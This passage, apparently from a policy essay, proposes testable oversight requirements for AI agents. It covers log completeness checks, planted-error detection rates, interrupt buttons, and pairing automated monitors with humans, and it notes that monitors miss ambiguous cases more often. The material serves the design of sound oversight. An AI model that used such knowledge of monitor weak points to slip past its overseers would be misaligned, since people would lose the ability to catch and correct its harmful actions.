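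The comparison with unsubscribe buttons also shows a weakness in the proposal. An inspector can click the button and see whether the emails stop. The same kind of test would work for an interrupt button, as long as the rule specified whether the agent must abandon or finish its current step. It wouldn't work for a display of the agent's reasoning and actions, because overseers could still miss most of the errors even if the display were present and accurate. Feng and colleagues recommend testing the effects on users, including unintended ones, and preparing evaluators to verify that each feature behaves as expected. The user tests matter more for a display meant to help people notice things.

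A detailed rule could also become outdated. Feng and colleagues expect new features to emerge as agents change. A rule that requires a certain result would last longer than one that requires a certain panel.

### What a testable requirement would measure

Zhu and Cai recommend testing oversight by measuring detection, intervention quality, time, mental load and recovery. The table lists a test for each of these and adds one for the completeness of the record.

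| Measure | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Compare the overseer's record with the target system's own log, and count the changes that are missing |
| Detection | Plant known errors in runs, and count hits and false alarms |
| Time | Compare the time people take to respond with the time before the effect becomes irreversible |
| Intervention | Check whether the person chose a suitable response and the agent obeyed it |
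| Recovery | Inspect the affected systems afterwards to see what damage remains |
| Mental load | Repeat the test with the usual number of agents and other tasks |

The drone rule suggests another test. Just as an inspector can ask a pilot which way the aircraft is heading, an inspector could question an agent's overseer without warning, asking things such as which account the agent is using and what it will do next, and compare the answers with the actual state of the system. Human factors researchers already use a version of this method when they pause a simulation to question the operator. This test would measure perceptual access more directly than inspecting the screen does.

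Measuring detection reliably would require many planted errors. If overseers caught 27 of 30, their measured hit rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 74% to 97%. With 270 of 300, the range would narrow to about 86% to 93%. Planting errors too often would make people unusually alert, but at one error in every 100 actions, 300 errors would require 30,000 actions. Most companies would therefore have to pool results from many overseers or rely on the provider's tests. The provider's results might not apply to a deployer whose staff supervise more agents or know less about the work than the people tested.

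The requirement could apply to the person and any automated monitors together, instead of the person alone. If a monitor catches most errors and a person handles the rest, the relevant figure is how many harmful actions take effect. Tests would have to include ambiguous cases as well as obvious ones, since monitors do much better on obvious cases. Companies would also need to repeat the tests when the model, the permissions or the interface changed.

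Regulators could start with whether logs are complete, which is much easier to test than whether overseers can detect problems. The test requires no recruits, because a program can compare an agent's log with a payment ledger. That comparison would have found the shop's missing refund.
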